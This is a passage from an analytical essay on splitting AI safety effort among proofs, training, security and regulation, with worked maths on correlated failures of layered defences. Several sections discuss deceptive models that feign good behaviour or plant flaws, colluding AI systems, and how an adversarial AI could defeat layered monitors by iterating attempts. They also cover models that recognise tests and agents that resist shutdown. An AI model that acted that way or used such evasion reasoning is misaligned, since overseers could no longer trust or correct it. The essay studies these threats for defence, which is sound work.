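| Add a layer that fails one time in 1,000 but shares the common cause | 1.000% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 0.510% |
| Add a layer that fails half the time but is immune to the common cause | 0.505% |

A poor layer that fails for different reasons from the others adds far more protection here than a nearly perfect one that fails for the same reason. Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are mostly unrelated to those of existing techniques.

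Layers can also fail together without any single common cause, if some cases are harder for all of them. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous users are experts, who get past each layer 55 per cent of the time, and the rest are novices, who get past each layer 5 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails one time in ten on average. But an expert gets past all four layers about 9 per cent of the time, so all four fail together for about 0.9 per cent of dangerous users. That is over ninety times the 0.01 per cent rate for independent layers.

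### Where security and regulation enter the formula

Proofs, training, security and regulation are not four layers in this sense, because security and regulation affect how well the others work.

If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone steals the chatbot's weights, that probability belongs in the formula in the same place as c, because theft defeats all four layers. The thief can remove the refusals and run the model without the other three. If only one theft in five would lead to serious harm, the developer would enter a fifth of the probability. Other prerequisites work the same way. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, divides the control of AI into ten levels, from physical hardware up to society, and points out that effects at a low level spread upwards. One of his examples is a badly designed data pipeline that undermines the filters on a model's output. Small risks of this kind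 roughly add up, so two prerequisites that each fail 1 per cent of the time together contribute about 2 per cent.

A law affects which protections companies install and how well they maintain them, so it mostly changes the q's (the layers' failure rates) rather than directly stopping a particular reply from reaching a user. This can greatly reduce the risk from a careless company. If a developer relies on refusals alone, with the same 1 per cent chance of theft, its risk is about 10.9 per cent, and a law that makes it add the other three layers cuts this to 1.01 per cent. For a company that already has all four, a law that halves every layer's failure rate reduces the total risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while a law that halves the chance of theft would cut the total to about 0.51 per cent.

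### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a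 program that other researchers had already tested several million times.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was seven in 10,000 tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

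Some students made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be hard for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, because an earlier project had removed its ambiguities.

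Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a team led by NASA had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities. They also stressed that they had claimed only that the failures were not independent. Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 18, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, voting would have cut it by a factor of roughly 600.

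### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

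The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The same mistake appeared across different models, agents and programming languages.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left those that two members shared. In the same way, extra layers shrink the product in the formula but do not change c.

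Language models share mistakes in other subjects too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

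When laboratories use models to check other models, the checker may miss mistakes that both make. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software. If similar models write a program, defend it and attack it in search of flaws, they may all overlook the same defect. But these experiments measured honest mistakes, so they don't show how often one model would help another deceive people.

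Redundancy can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals and any disagreement turns the lights red. An AI developer could similarly pause an agent whenever two models disagree about whether an action is allowed. This only works if the agent can stop safely, and it won't catch a mistake that both models make.

### Seven techniques against seven conditions

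Dung and Mai asked which techniques for training or designing safe AI would fail in the same circumstances. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. For each of the 49 pairs, they used published research to judge whether the technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, and answered yes, no or unclear.

The conditions are that

- developers won't pay the technique's cost in money or performance;
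- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
- judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
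|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People compare a model's replies | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model compares replies using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of, say, honesty | 2 | 0 |
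| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way developers already train models. But all three may fail under the same five conditions, such as when models learn early to feign good behaviour. A developer that uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

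Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these failures, but a system built as a Scientist AI would probably be less capable than its competitors for some time, and iterated amplification takes a great deal of human work. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue such methods more easily than companies in a race. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only condition on the list that defeats both is that good behaviour fails to carry over. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading AI system.

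Dung and Mai call their scoring exploratory, and it has clear weaknesses. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both, which would raise its total from two to four. They also list extreme ability as a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text but mark it unclear in the table. Yes-or-no scores don't show how likely a failure is, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail against different deceptive models. High cost also differs from the other failure conditions, because it gives developers a reason not to use a technique but doesn't make the technique less effective.

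Adding more scorers would show how much the scores depend on two people's judgement. The scores might still be unreliable, because experts who have read the same papers could make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The finding about the three cheap techniques is the best supported, because all three rely on the same kind of training. It is also the most useful to a laboratory, which probably already uses at least two of the techniques.

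Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests, security and law. A verified boundary like Moon and Varshney's would not share the easier techniques' weakness to deception. This is one of the best arguments for putting some effort into proofs, even if they can establish only narrow properties.

### Adversaries who look for the gaps

Some critics think comparing failure modes works for accidents but not for intelligent opponents. An adversary can deliberately cause several failures that would almost never coincide by chance, and a sufficiently capable AI system might make every protection its developers had built fail together.

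Suppose again that each of four layers fails on one attempt in ten. An attacker who varies the whole attack at random will need about 10,000 attempts on average to beat all four at once. But if the attacker can see which layers an attempt has beaten, and can keep the parts that worked while changing the rest, each layer takes about ten attempts and all four take about forty. The attempts needed for each layer are now added together instead of multiplied, as with a combination lock whose dials each click at the right number.

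Supporters of layering reply that a misaligned AI system wouldn't know every defence in place and couldn't safely find out, because a failed attempt might set off an alarm. Some layers also restrict an AI system's abilities or access, which leaves it less able to attack the others.

The strength of this reply depends on how reliably the alarms detect attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack, an attacker who needs forty attempts will escape detection about two times in three. If the chance is 10 per cent, the attacker will escape less than 2 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore gain a lot by investigating failed attempts and by not revealing which layer blocked them.

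The reply works best for a single new model in a closely watched laboratory. It is weaker for a public chatbot, since people can open new accounts and share what they learn. AI agents can share what they learn too, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A model's training data may also describe common safety techniques. It would therefore be safer to include some protections that still work even when the adversary knows all about them, such as a correctly implemented cryptographic signature.

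Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that some basic lessons from the study of accidental failures apply to deliberate attacks. They mention a common view that redundancy without diversity is useless against a systematic attack. For example, a prompt that gets past one copy of a filter will also get past a second copy. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that barriers use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For an AI agent, a monitor that reads its reasoning and a firewall that checks signatures are a fairly diverse pair, because an argument that persuades the monitor has no effect on the firewall.

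### What would defeat all four kinds of work

Proofs, training, security and regulation can be compared in the same way. The first three conditions in the table are common causes that could weaken all four, while the others have narrower effects.

| Condition | Proofs | Training | Security | Regulation | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong specification of what to prevent | Guarantee the wrong property | Rewards the wrong behaviour | Permits the harmful action | Audits check the wrong rule | All four |
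| A deceptive model that also does safety work | Theorem is weaker than it looks | Model behaves well only in tests | Code contains a planted flaw | Audit or safety case misleads | All four |
| Haste under competition | Nobody reviews the assumptions | Developers cut testing short | Staff dismiss alerts | Companies choose easy tests | All four |
| A flaw in the processor | May no longer hold | Little effect | May let an attacker in | Little effect | Two |
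| Requests unlike those in training | Little effect if the proof covers them | Refusals fail | Little effect | Old test results mislead | Two |
| A regulator without expert staff | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Nobody notices violations | One |

A wrong specification is especially dangerous when everyone works from it. Suppose a laboratory decides that its agents must never send model weights outside the company, but forgets to include the notes that explain how to train such a model. The proof, the training, the firewall and the audit may then all work as specified while the notes leak. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which researchers wrote two specifications independently and checked mathematically that they agreed before any programming began. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications, so only their wording differed. Having two teams write the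 safety requirements separately would take little work compared with building the protections.

A laboratory can reduce the risk from a deceptive model by having people, small checking programs or another company's model check its work. The kernel of a proof assistant is the best checker for a proof because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Another company's model is a weaker check because models share mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, though it is less likely to have the same hidden goal as the model it checks. People should concentrate on what the kernel can't check, such as whether the theorem says what they meant.

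Haste can make all the layers of protection much more likely to fail together, even if it defeats none of them completely. If a race between laboratories doubles the failure rate of each of four independent layers, the chance that all four fail rises sixteenfold. Regulation is unusual among the four kinds of work because it can slow the race directly, by making competitors delay together. But the race can also lead legislators to weaken or postpone the law.

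### Whether extra layers make people careless

When people believe they have many protections, they may take less care with each one. Knight and Leveson describe how this happened in the debate about N-version programming. Some engineers argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program needed to be, since voting would correct the errors. Others wanted to accept an output without an independent check whenever two versions agreed. Someone suggested buying the software by mail order from hobbyists. These shortcuts made sense only if different versions very rarely made the same mistake, which nobody had established.

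A little carelessness can cancel the benefit of an extra layer. Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000. If the laboratory adds a fourth and then relaxes, so that each layer fails one time in five, all four will fail together one time in 625, which is more often than the original three. Even less carelessness is enough when a common cause can defeat every layer at once. If the probability of that, c, is 1 per cent, a fourth layer lowers the risk only from about 1.10 to 1.01 per cent. If the laboratory responds by increasing the number of dangerous customers it accepts by a tenth, expected harm rises slightly.

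A layer of protection can also create new dangers. For example, a monitor that reads every conversation gives thieves another system to break into. If it raises the chance that all the layers fail together from 1 to 1.1 per cent, it does more harm than good.

People can also easily count protections that aren't in use, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic had not applied to their own tests.

Layers can still help, since voting reduced failures considerably with both human and AI programmers. The benefit is worth measuring, though this can be difficult. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. By the 3/n rule, showing that four layers fail together less than once in 10,000 attacks takes about 30,000 attacks without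 a joint failure, which a laboratory could manage with automated testing. Showing that they fail together less than once in a billion attacks would take about three billion.

It takes less work to test each layer only on the attacks that beat the previous ones. Suppose the first layer misses 10 per cent of attacks, and the second, third and fourth miss 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the attacks that reach them. Then about 3 per cent of attacks get through all four, over 300 times as many as if the layers were independent and each missed 10 per cent. A few hundred attacks at each stage would be enough to detect a difference that large. These tests can't measure the chance that someone steals the weights or that the model recognizes a test, so the developer has to estimate those risks separately and include them in c.

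## Principles for dividing effort

A developer that has measured how often its layers fail together still has to decide how much to spend on each. It could calculate this exactly if it knew how much each extra pound would improve each layer's safety. Nobody knows that, so people rely on principles such as "secure the weights first". Doing the calculation with invented numbers is still useful because it shows when such principles hold.

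### The best split of a budget

Suppose a developer has a budget B to divide among n layers of protection. If it spends xᵢ on layer i, that layer fails with probability qᵢ(xᵢ), which falls as spending rises. If the layers fail independently, the developer wants to choose x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to minimise

R = q₁(x₁) × q₂(x₂) × … × qₙ(xₙ),

where the amounts add up to B. At the best split, the last unit spent on each layer reduces R equally. Otherwise the developer could lower the risk by moving a unit from a layer where it does less to one where it does more. A layer should get nothing if even its first unit would do less good than the last unit spent elsewhere.

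If a developer divides a budget of 10 between two layers, spending x on the first and y on the second, the first fails at a rate of (1 + x)⁻² and the second at a rate of (1 + y)⁻¹. The total risk is the product of these rates. A small extra amount spent on the first layer lowers the total risk by a fraction 2/(1 + x) per unit, and on the second by 1/(1 + y). At the best split these fractions are equal, so 1 + x = 2(1 + y). Since x + y = 10, the best split is x = 7 and y = 3, and the total risk is 1/64 × 1/4 = 1/256, or 0.39 per cent.

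| Spent on first layer | Spent on second layer | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.39% | 2.38% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.41% | 2.40% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.46% | 2.45% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.83% | 2.81% |

Small errors in the split hardly matter. A developer that chose 6 and 4 would have a risk within 5% of the lowest possible, and real estimates of failure rates are unlikely to be that accurate. Giving the second layer nothing is a more serious mistake because it more than doubles the risk.

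The last column adds a 2 per cent chance of a common cause that defeats both layers. Halving that chance would lower the risk at the best split from 2.4 to 1.4 per cent, while moving from the worst split in the table to the best lowers it by less than half as much. Halving the chance would be worthwhile even if it took up to about 4 units away from the layers. If it took 3 units, for example, the best split of the other 7 would be 5 and 2, and the total risk would be 1.9 per cent.

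Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) give a convenient version of the rule in *Defence in Depth*. They study human extinction, which requires three defences to fail: preventing a catastrophe, stopping it from becoming global, and surviving it. Halving any defence's probability of failure halves the total risk, so they recommend asking which probability the money could halve the most times. Comparing reductions in percentage points would be misleading, because cutting one defence's failure rate from 90 to 80 per cent reduces the total risk by a ninth, while cutting another's from 20 to 10 per cent halves it.

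The paper gives the example of a large asteroid. Once it has hit the Earth, almost nothing could stop the damage from becoming global, so the paper favours spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food production. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out interactions between defences. AI safety has many of these, such as security rules that keep safety researchers away from the model they need to study.

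### When one method should get everything

The calculation doesn't always favour spreading the money. Suppose each unit spent on the first layer halves its failure rate, and each unit spent on the second cuts its failure rate by 30 per cent, however much the developer has already spent. The risk is then

R = 0.5ˣ × 0.7ʸ.

Moving a unit from the second layer to the first always multiplies the risk by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The developer should therefore put all 10 units into the first layer, which gives a risk of about 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for an equal split. Putting everything into one layer is best whenever failure rates fall exponentially with spending, because the most productive layer stays the most productive however much is spent on it.

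Spreading effort therefore needs another reason. One is that each successive halving of a layer's failure rate takes more effort. In the earlier illustration, the first unit spent on the first layer cuts its failure rate by three-quarters, but the eighth cuts it by only about a fifth. Even then, a developer with a budget of 1 unit or less should spend it all on the first layer. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg likewise conclude that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot. A small charity therefore doesn't need to copy the whole field's mix.

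The other reason to divide effort is uncertainty about what works. Suppose one of two methods halves the risk with every unit and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which. Putting all 10 units into one method gives an even chance of cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent and an even chance of leaving it at 100 per cent, so the overall risk is about 50 per cent. Putting 5 units into each gives a risk of 3.1 per cent, whichever one works.

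These calculations also assume that one person controls the whole budget. If others have already put 7 units into the first layer in the earlier example, a donor with 3 units should give all of them to the second. But a company might respond by cutting its own spending on the second layer, in which case the donor's money would mostly replace the company's.

### Prove what people can specify, and train for the rest

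One principle is to assign each method the work it can do. Formal proofs suit requirements that engineers can state exactly, such as what a firewall must block, but not qualities like tact that nobody can put into a formula. Somani (2026), in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, an opinion piece for business leaders, argues for investing early in proofs. He values them for making whole classes of failure impossible within a defined boundary, as the programming language Rust does for many memory errors. Developers can then stop testing for those failures in each version they prove.

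Somani's example of a failure also shows where the principle can mislead. Robodebt, an automated system run by the Australian government, sent people false notices of welfare debts because it averaged their income over time. Someone who earned $13,000 in one part of the year and claimed benefits only while out of work might appear to have earned $500 every fortnight. Somani blames reliance on testing, but if the specification had called for averaging, a proof that the program averaged correctly would have succeeded and the notices would still have been wrong.

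The principle also leaves open how much to spend on proof, and experts have not rated proof highly as a use of money. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with two statements about areas of technical research. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The "tractability" statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey ranked 76 areas by the product of their two average ratings.

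| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Training with AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |

Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities. The experts disagreed most about building AI systems with verifiable designs. Their ratings of that area had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on a scale that spans only 4 points.

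These rankings are rough. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and many areas have scores from only three or four of them. The survey also closed in March 2025, long before Claude's proofs for 123 libraries, so the low score for tractability may be out of date for ordinary software. It is probably still about right for neural networks, since proving has become faster but the specifications are still missing.

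### Secure the prerequisites first

Theft of the weights is a common cause. In the illustration, halving the common cause was worth up to 40% of the budget, which is a strong argument for starting with security.

Putting security first is bad advice if a laboratory takes it to mean that security must be finished before other safety work begins. Protection against the most capable states may take years, and a laboratory that postponed its other safety work until then would be releasing untested models in the meantime. Preventing theft also doesn't prevent every harm. A company that publishes its weights gains nothing by guarding them, and a chatbot that flatters its users can hurt them even if nobody steals it.

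The right time to pay for security also depends on the size of the budget. The survey's experts rated access control among the most important areas but doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas like this, about half of them in security engineering, and concluded that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A laboratory or government can pay for such programmes, but a small funder that follows the principle may spend its whole budget on a fraction of a secure data centre.

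*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also shows a gap between importance and cost-effectiveness. Fourteen experts at a workshop scored priorities for AI security, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. Two ways of protecting model weights with special hardware ranked among the ten most important priorities but not the ten most cost-effective. The same was true of formal verification of security properties, which ranked ninth for importance. The most cost-effective priority was a free library of security tools and guidance. Only sharing information about incidents and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents made the top ten on both measures.

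Standards for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, but three of the authors have a financial interest in that result. They work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories, and two of them co-founded it. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The financial interest is less likely to explain why the cost-effectiveness list differs from the list of important priorities, because Irregular also sells audits, and auditing protocols made only the second list.

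### Favour methods that fail for different reasons

Dung and Mai recommend this even if it somewhat reduces reliability, and the math of common-cause failures supports them. They say that proofs can fail too, either because the formal definition of safety is too narrow or because a provably safe system performs so poorly that nobody uses it.

The principle misleads when it is applied to that second kind of failure. Suppose a new way of building AI systems would halve the remaining risk if every leading laboratory adopted it, but the chance that they will is only 5 per cent. Its expected benefit is a 2.5 per cent reduction in risk. An improvement to existing training that cuts the risk by 10 per cent, and that laboratories are sure to adopt, has four times the expected benefit, even though it shares most of the weaknesses of their current methods.

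A funder can raise the chance that the new method is adopted, for example by paying researchers to make it cheaper or by supporting a law that requires it. If that chance rose to 30 per cent, the expected benefit would be 15 per cent and the new method would be the better investment.

Methods that look different can still fail in the same cases, as independently written programs often did in N-version programming. A funder should therefore set aside some money to test whether two methods fail in different cases before paying extra for that difference.

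### Fund what companies will not

A company that bears only part of the harm it might cause will spend too little on safety. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage, of which the company would suffer $30 million. The company loses $20 million by buying the measure, although society as a whole gains $150 million. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in cases like this. They point out that AI companies face state attacks that no company can handle alone.

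But companies also decline work that isn't worth doing, so a funder needs to know why they refused. The costs may exceed the company's own benefit, as in the example, or its engineers may have tried the idea and found that it didn't work.

Public money can also replace private money. If a foundation spends £5 million on testing when a company would otherwise have spent £4 million on it, the foundation has added only £1 million of testing. A law requiring the security measure above would produce the same protection and leave most of the bill with a company that can afford it. Some work also requires access that outsiders lack. For example, OpenAI had not applied its monitors to its own tests, and no foundation could have done so.

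Outside funding is most useful for work that many people can use and no company owns, such as repairs to open-source software, tests for failures that no existing test covers, and devices for verifying compliance with treaties. It is harder to justify for protecting one rich company's model weights, unless the government gets something in return, such as the right to inspect.

### Prefer work that pays off in time

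In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early. He gives three reasons: nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join the effort later. He adds that even if AI is unlikely to arrive soon, people may be underinvesting in that possibility, because they won't have another chance to prepare for it.

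Spending on an unlikely scenario can reduce risk more than spending on a likely one. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20 per cent chance that dangerous systems arrive in two years and an 80 per cent chance that they arrive in fifteen. A million pounds spent on preparing for the early case would cut the risk in that case by 1 percentage point, because few others are working on it. The same sum spent on the late case would cut the risk there by only 0.1 points, because many others will contribute before then. The expected reductions are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points for the early case and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points for the late one.

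A slow project can still be the better choice under this principle. Suppose a verified operating system for AI data centres would take five years, and there is a 60 per cent chance that dangerous AI systems take longer than that to arrive. The alternative is a quick repair that helps whenever they arrive. The operating system is the better choice if, when finished in time, it does more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much good as the repair. Slow projects also suffer most from delay. The repair can start next year, but the operating system may have to start now to be finished in time.

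Estimates of how long a project will take have also become less reliable, because AI can now write proofs quickly. Before rejecting a project because it would finish too late, a funder should check which parts still need people or laboratory experiments and which parts AI could speed up.

### Keep some effort movable

The division of effort can change over time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a funder who controls all the community's money for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. The aim is to find the spending schedule most likely to make AGI go well.

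A schedule can be much better than a fixed split if early results show what works. In the example with one useful method and one useless one, an equal split gave a risk of 3.1 per cent. Suppose the funder instead spends 1 unit on each, sees which one worked, and puts the other 8 units into it. The useful method then gets 9 units in total, and the risk falls to 0.2 per cent. This depends on the first unit giving a clear answer, which it often won't, because a year of research on a deep question may show nothing even if the approach is right.

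Dung and Mai also suggest keeping methods in reserve. For example, researchers could develop a way of training agents that don't resist being switched off, to use if resistance becomes a serious problem with the usual methods. Somebody has to keep such a method up to date, or it won't work on newer models.

Money is much easier to move than people, and few people will spend years learning a subject if their funding may disappear. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency company FTX, made $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. When the company collapsed in November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to give money back. A funder that wants flexibility would do better to keep some cash and computing time in reserve than to put all its researchers on short contracts.

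### What the field spends now

Several of these principles require knowing what others already fund. No funder, company or government appears to publish its spending divided among proofs, training, security and regulation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one researcher's compilation of documented grants up to June 2026, comes closest. It lists $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023, with governance up from $0.4 million in 2018. Since about 2023, governments have supplied more of the money than philanthropists. The largest government entries are $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA.

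These figures are useful for tracking trends but not for estimating each area's share of spending. The compilation contains about $335 million in grants from 2024 to mid-2026, while *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million in 2025. At least one must be far from complete, or the two must define AI safety differently. Neither covers what companies spend on their own staff and computers, which is probably most of the money spent on training methods and on protecting model weights.

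Grant totals can make a research area look more neglected than it is. The compilation records only about $1 million in grants for research on the inner workings of neural networks, but a count of papers on the subject rises from about 34 in 2020 to 657 by 2025. Companies and universities probably pay most of these researchers through ordinary salaries, which don't appear in grant totals.

The bulletin does show how concentrated philanthropic money is, with Coefficient Giving forecast to donate more in 2026 than all the other listed funders combined. A smaller donor looking for neglected work could learn more by asking what Coefficient Giving has turned down, and why, than by studying totals for the field.

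### What separates the four positions

People who accept all these principles can still disagree about where to spend the next million. Much of the disagreement comes from different factual beliefs about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how much proofs cost, how reliable training is, and whether governments will act. The table lists beliefs that would make each position reasonable, though not everyone who holds a position shares all of them.

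| Position | Time available | Proofs | Training and tests | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof first | Long, or AI speeds up the work | Soon affordable, including specifications | Too weak for very capable systems | Possible once developers can supply proofs |
| Empirical work first | Short | Affordable only for some software | Good enough to improve step by step | Uncertain |
| Layered mix | Unknown | Useful in places | Useful, but with shared weaknesses | Partly achievable |
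| Rules or slowdown first | Short | Too slow without more time | Unreliable | Achievable, or worth trying at long odds |

Dalrymple and colleagues support the proof-first position with a comparison to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers came to understand the theory better, failures fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison shows how much theory can achieve once it exists, but it is less useful for judging how soon a theory of AI might arrive or what to do until then. People in the 1870s could inspect their bridges and limit the loads, and many AI researchers would say that testing and monitoring are the equivalent today.

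Hatfield-Dodds, who is closer to the empirical position, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He also doubts that the world could avoid the problem by building only tools that answer questions and never act. Someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and having a robot carry out the answer, which would take only a few extra lines of unverified code. If he is right, proofs about software can't replace work on how models behave.

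Of the four beliefs, the one about how much work proofs take may be the easiest to check. A funder could pay for several verification projects of different kinds and record how much time went into the proof and how much into the specification. If both proving and writing specifications for new software became easy, the proof-first position would be much stronger. If only proving became easier, Hatfield-Dodds's position would look better. The belief about the reliability of training is harder to check, because models may detect that they are being tested.

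The layered mix makes the most sense for people who are unsure about all four beliefs, for the same reason that an equal split made sense between two unknown methods. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similarly broad approach, covering research on assessing risks and on specifying, building and verifying systems. Such a list is a reasonable starting point for an international document, but a funder with limited money still has to decide what to leave out.

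People who agree about timing can still disagree about how to divide effort. O'Brien and colleagues noted in May 2025 that the heads of leading AI companies had suggested human-level systems might arrive within two to five years. Someone who accepts that could conclude that only tests and monitors will be ready in time, or that nothing will be ready and governments must slow development down. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, moved from technical research to communications and policy. Tallinn's priorities of speed limits and off-switches follow a similar logic.

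These two people disagree mainly about how likely governments are to act. Suppose a strict law would halve the risk, and £10 million could go either to a campaign for that law or to security, where it would certainly cut the risk by 0.5 per cent. If the campaign raises the chance of the law by 2 percentage points, it cuts the expected risk by 1 per cent and is the better choice. If it raises the chance by only half a point, it cuts the expected risk by 0.25 per cent and security is better. Few people can estimate the effect of a political campaign accurately enough to distinguish these two cases.

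## Three decisions to move effort: ARIA, Anthropic and OpenAI

Funders and laboratories have to act even when they can't estimate such effects well. Since November 2025, the British research agency ARIA has redirected most of a programme on formal guarantees, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved staff to safety work or paused model training.

### Why ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier like the one in the chemical plant example. ARIA hoped that working examples would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

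Under the plan, some teams would build proof tools, a new machine-learning organization would develop AI systems that could use them, and other teams would apply the results to things like energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for the machine-learning organization. It expected the organization to be based in the United Kingdom and to have a diverse board overseeing decisions about the release of its technology.

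In November 2025 Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He told ARIA that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought commercial models would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

This follows the principle of funding what companies will not. If there was an 80 per cent chance that commercial models would gain the skills in time, the new organization would have mattered in only one case in five. To match a project that was useful either way, it would have had to do five times as much good in that case. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, but Dalrymple was also right not to treat that as reason enough to continue.

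Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries, announced eleven months later, support his forecast for software. The original plan also needed a reliable world model of a power grid, and the proofs don't show that a commercial model can write one.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds a second reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. By then Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser.

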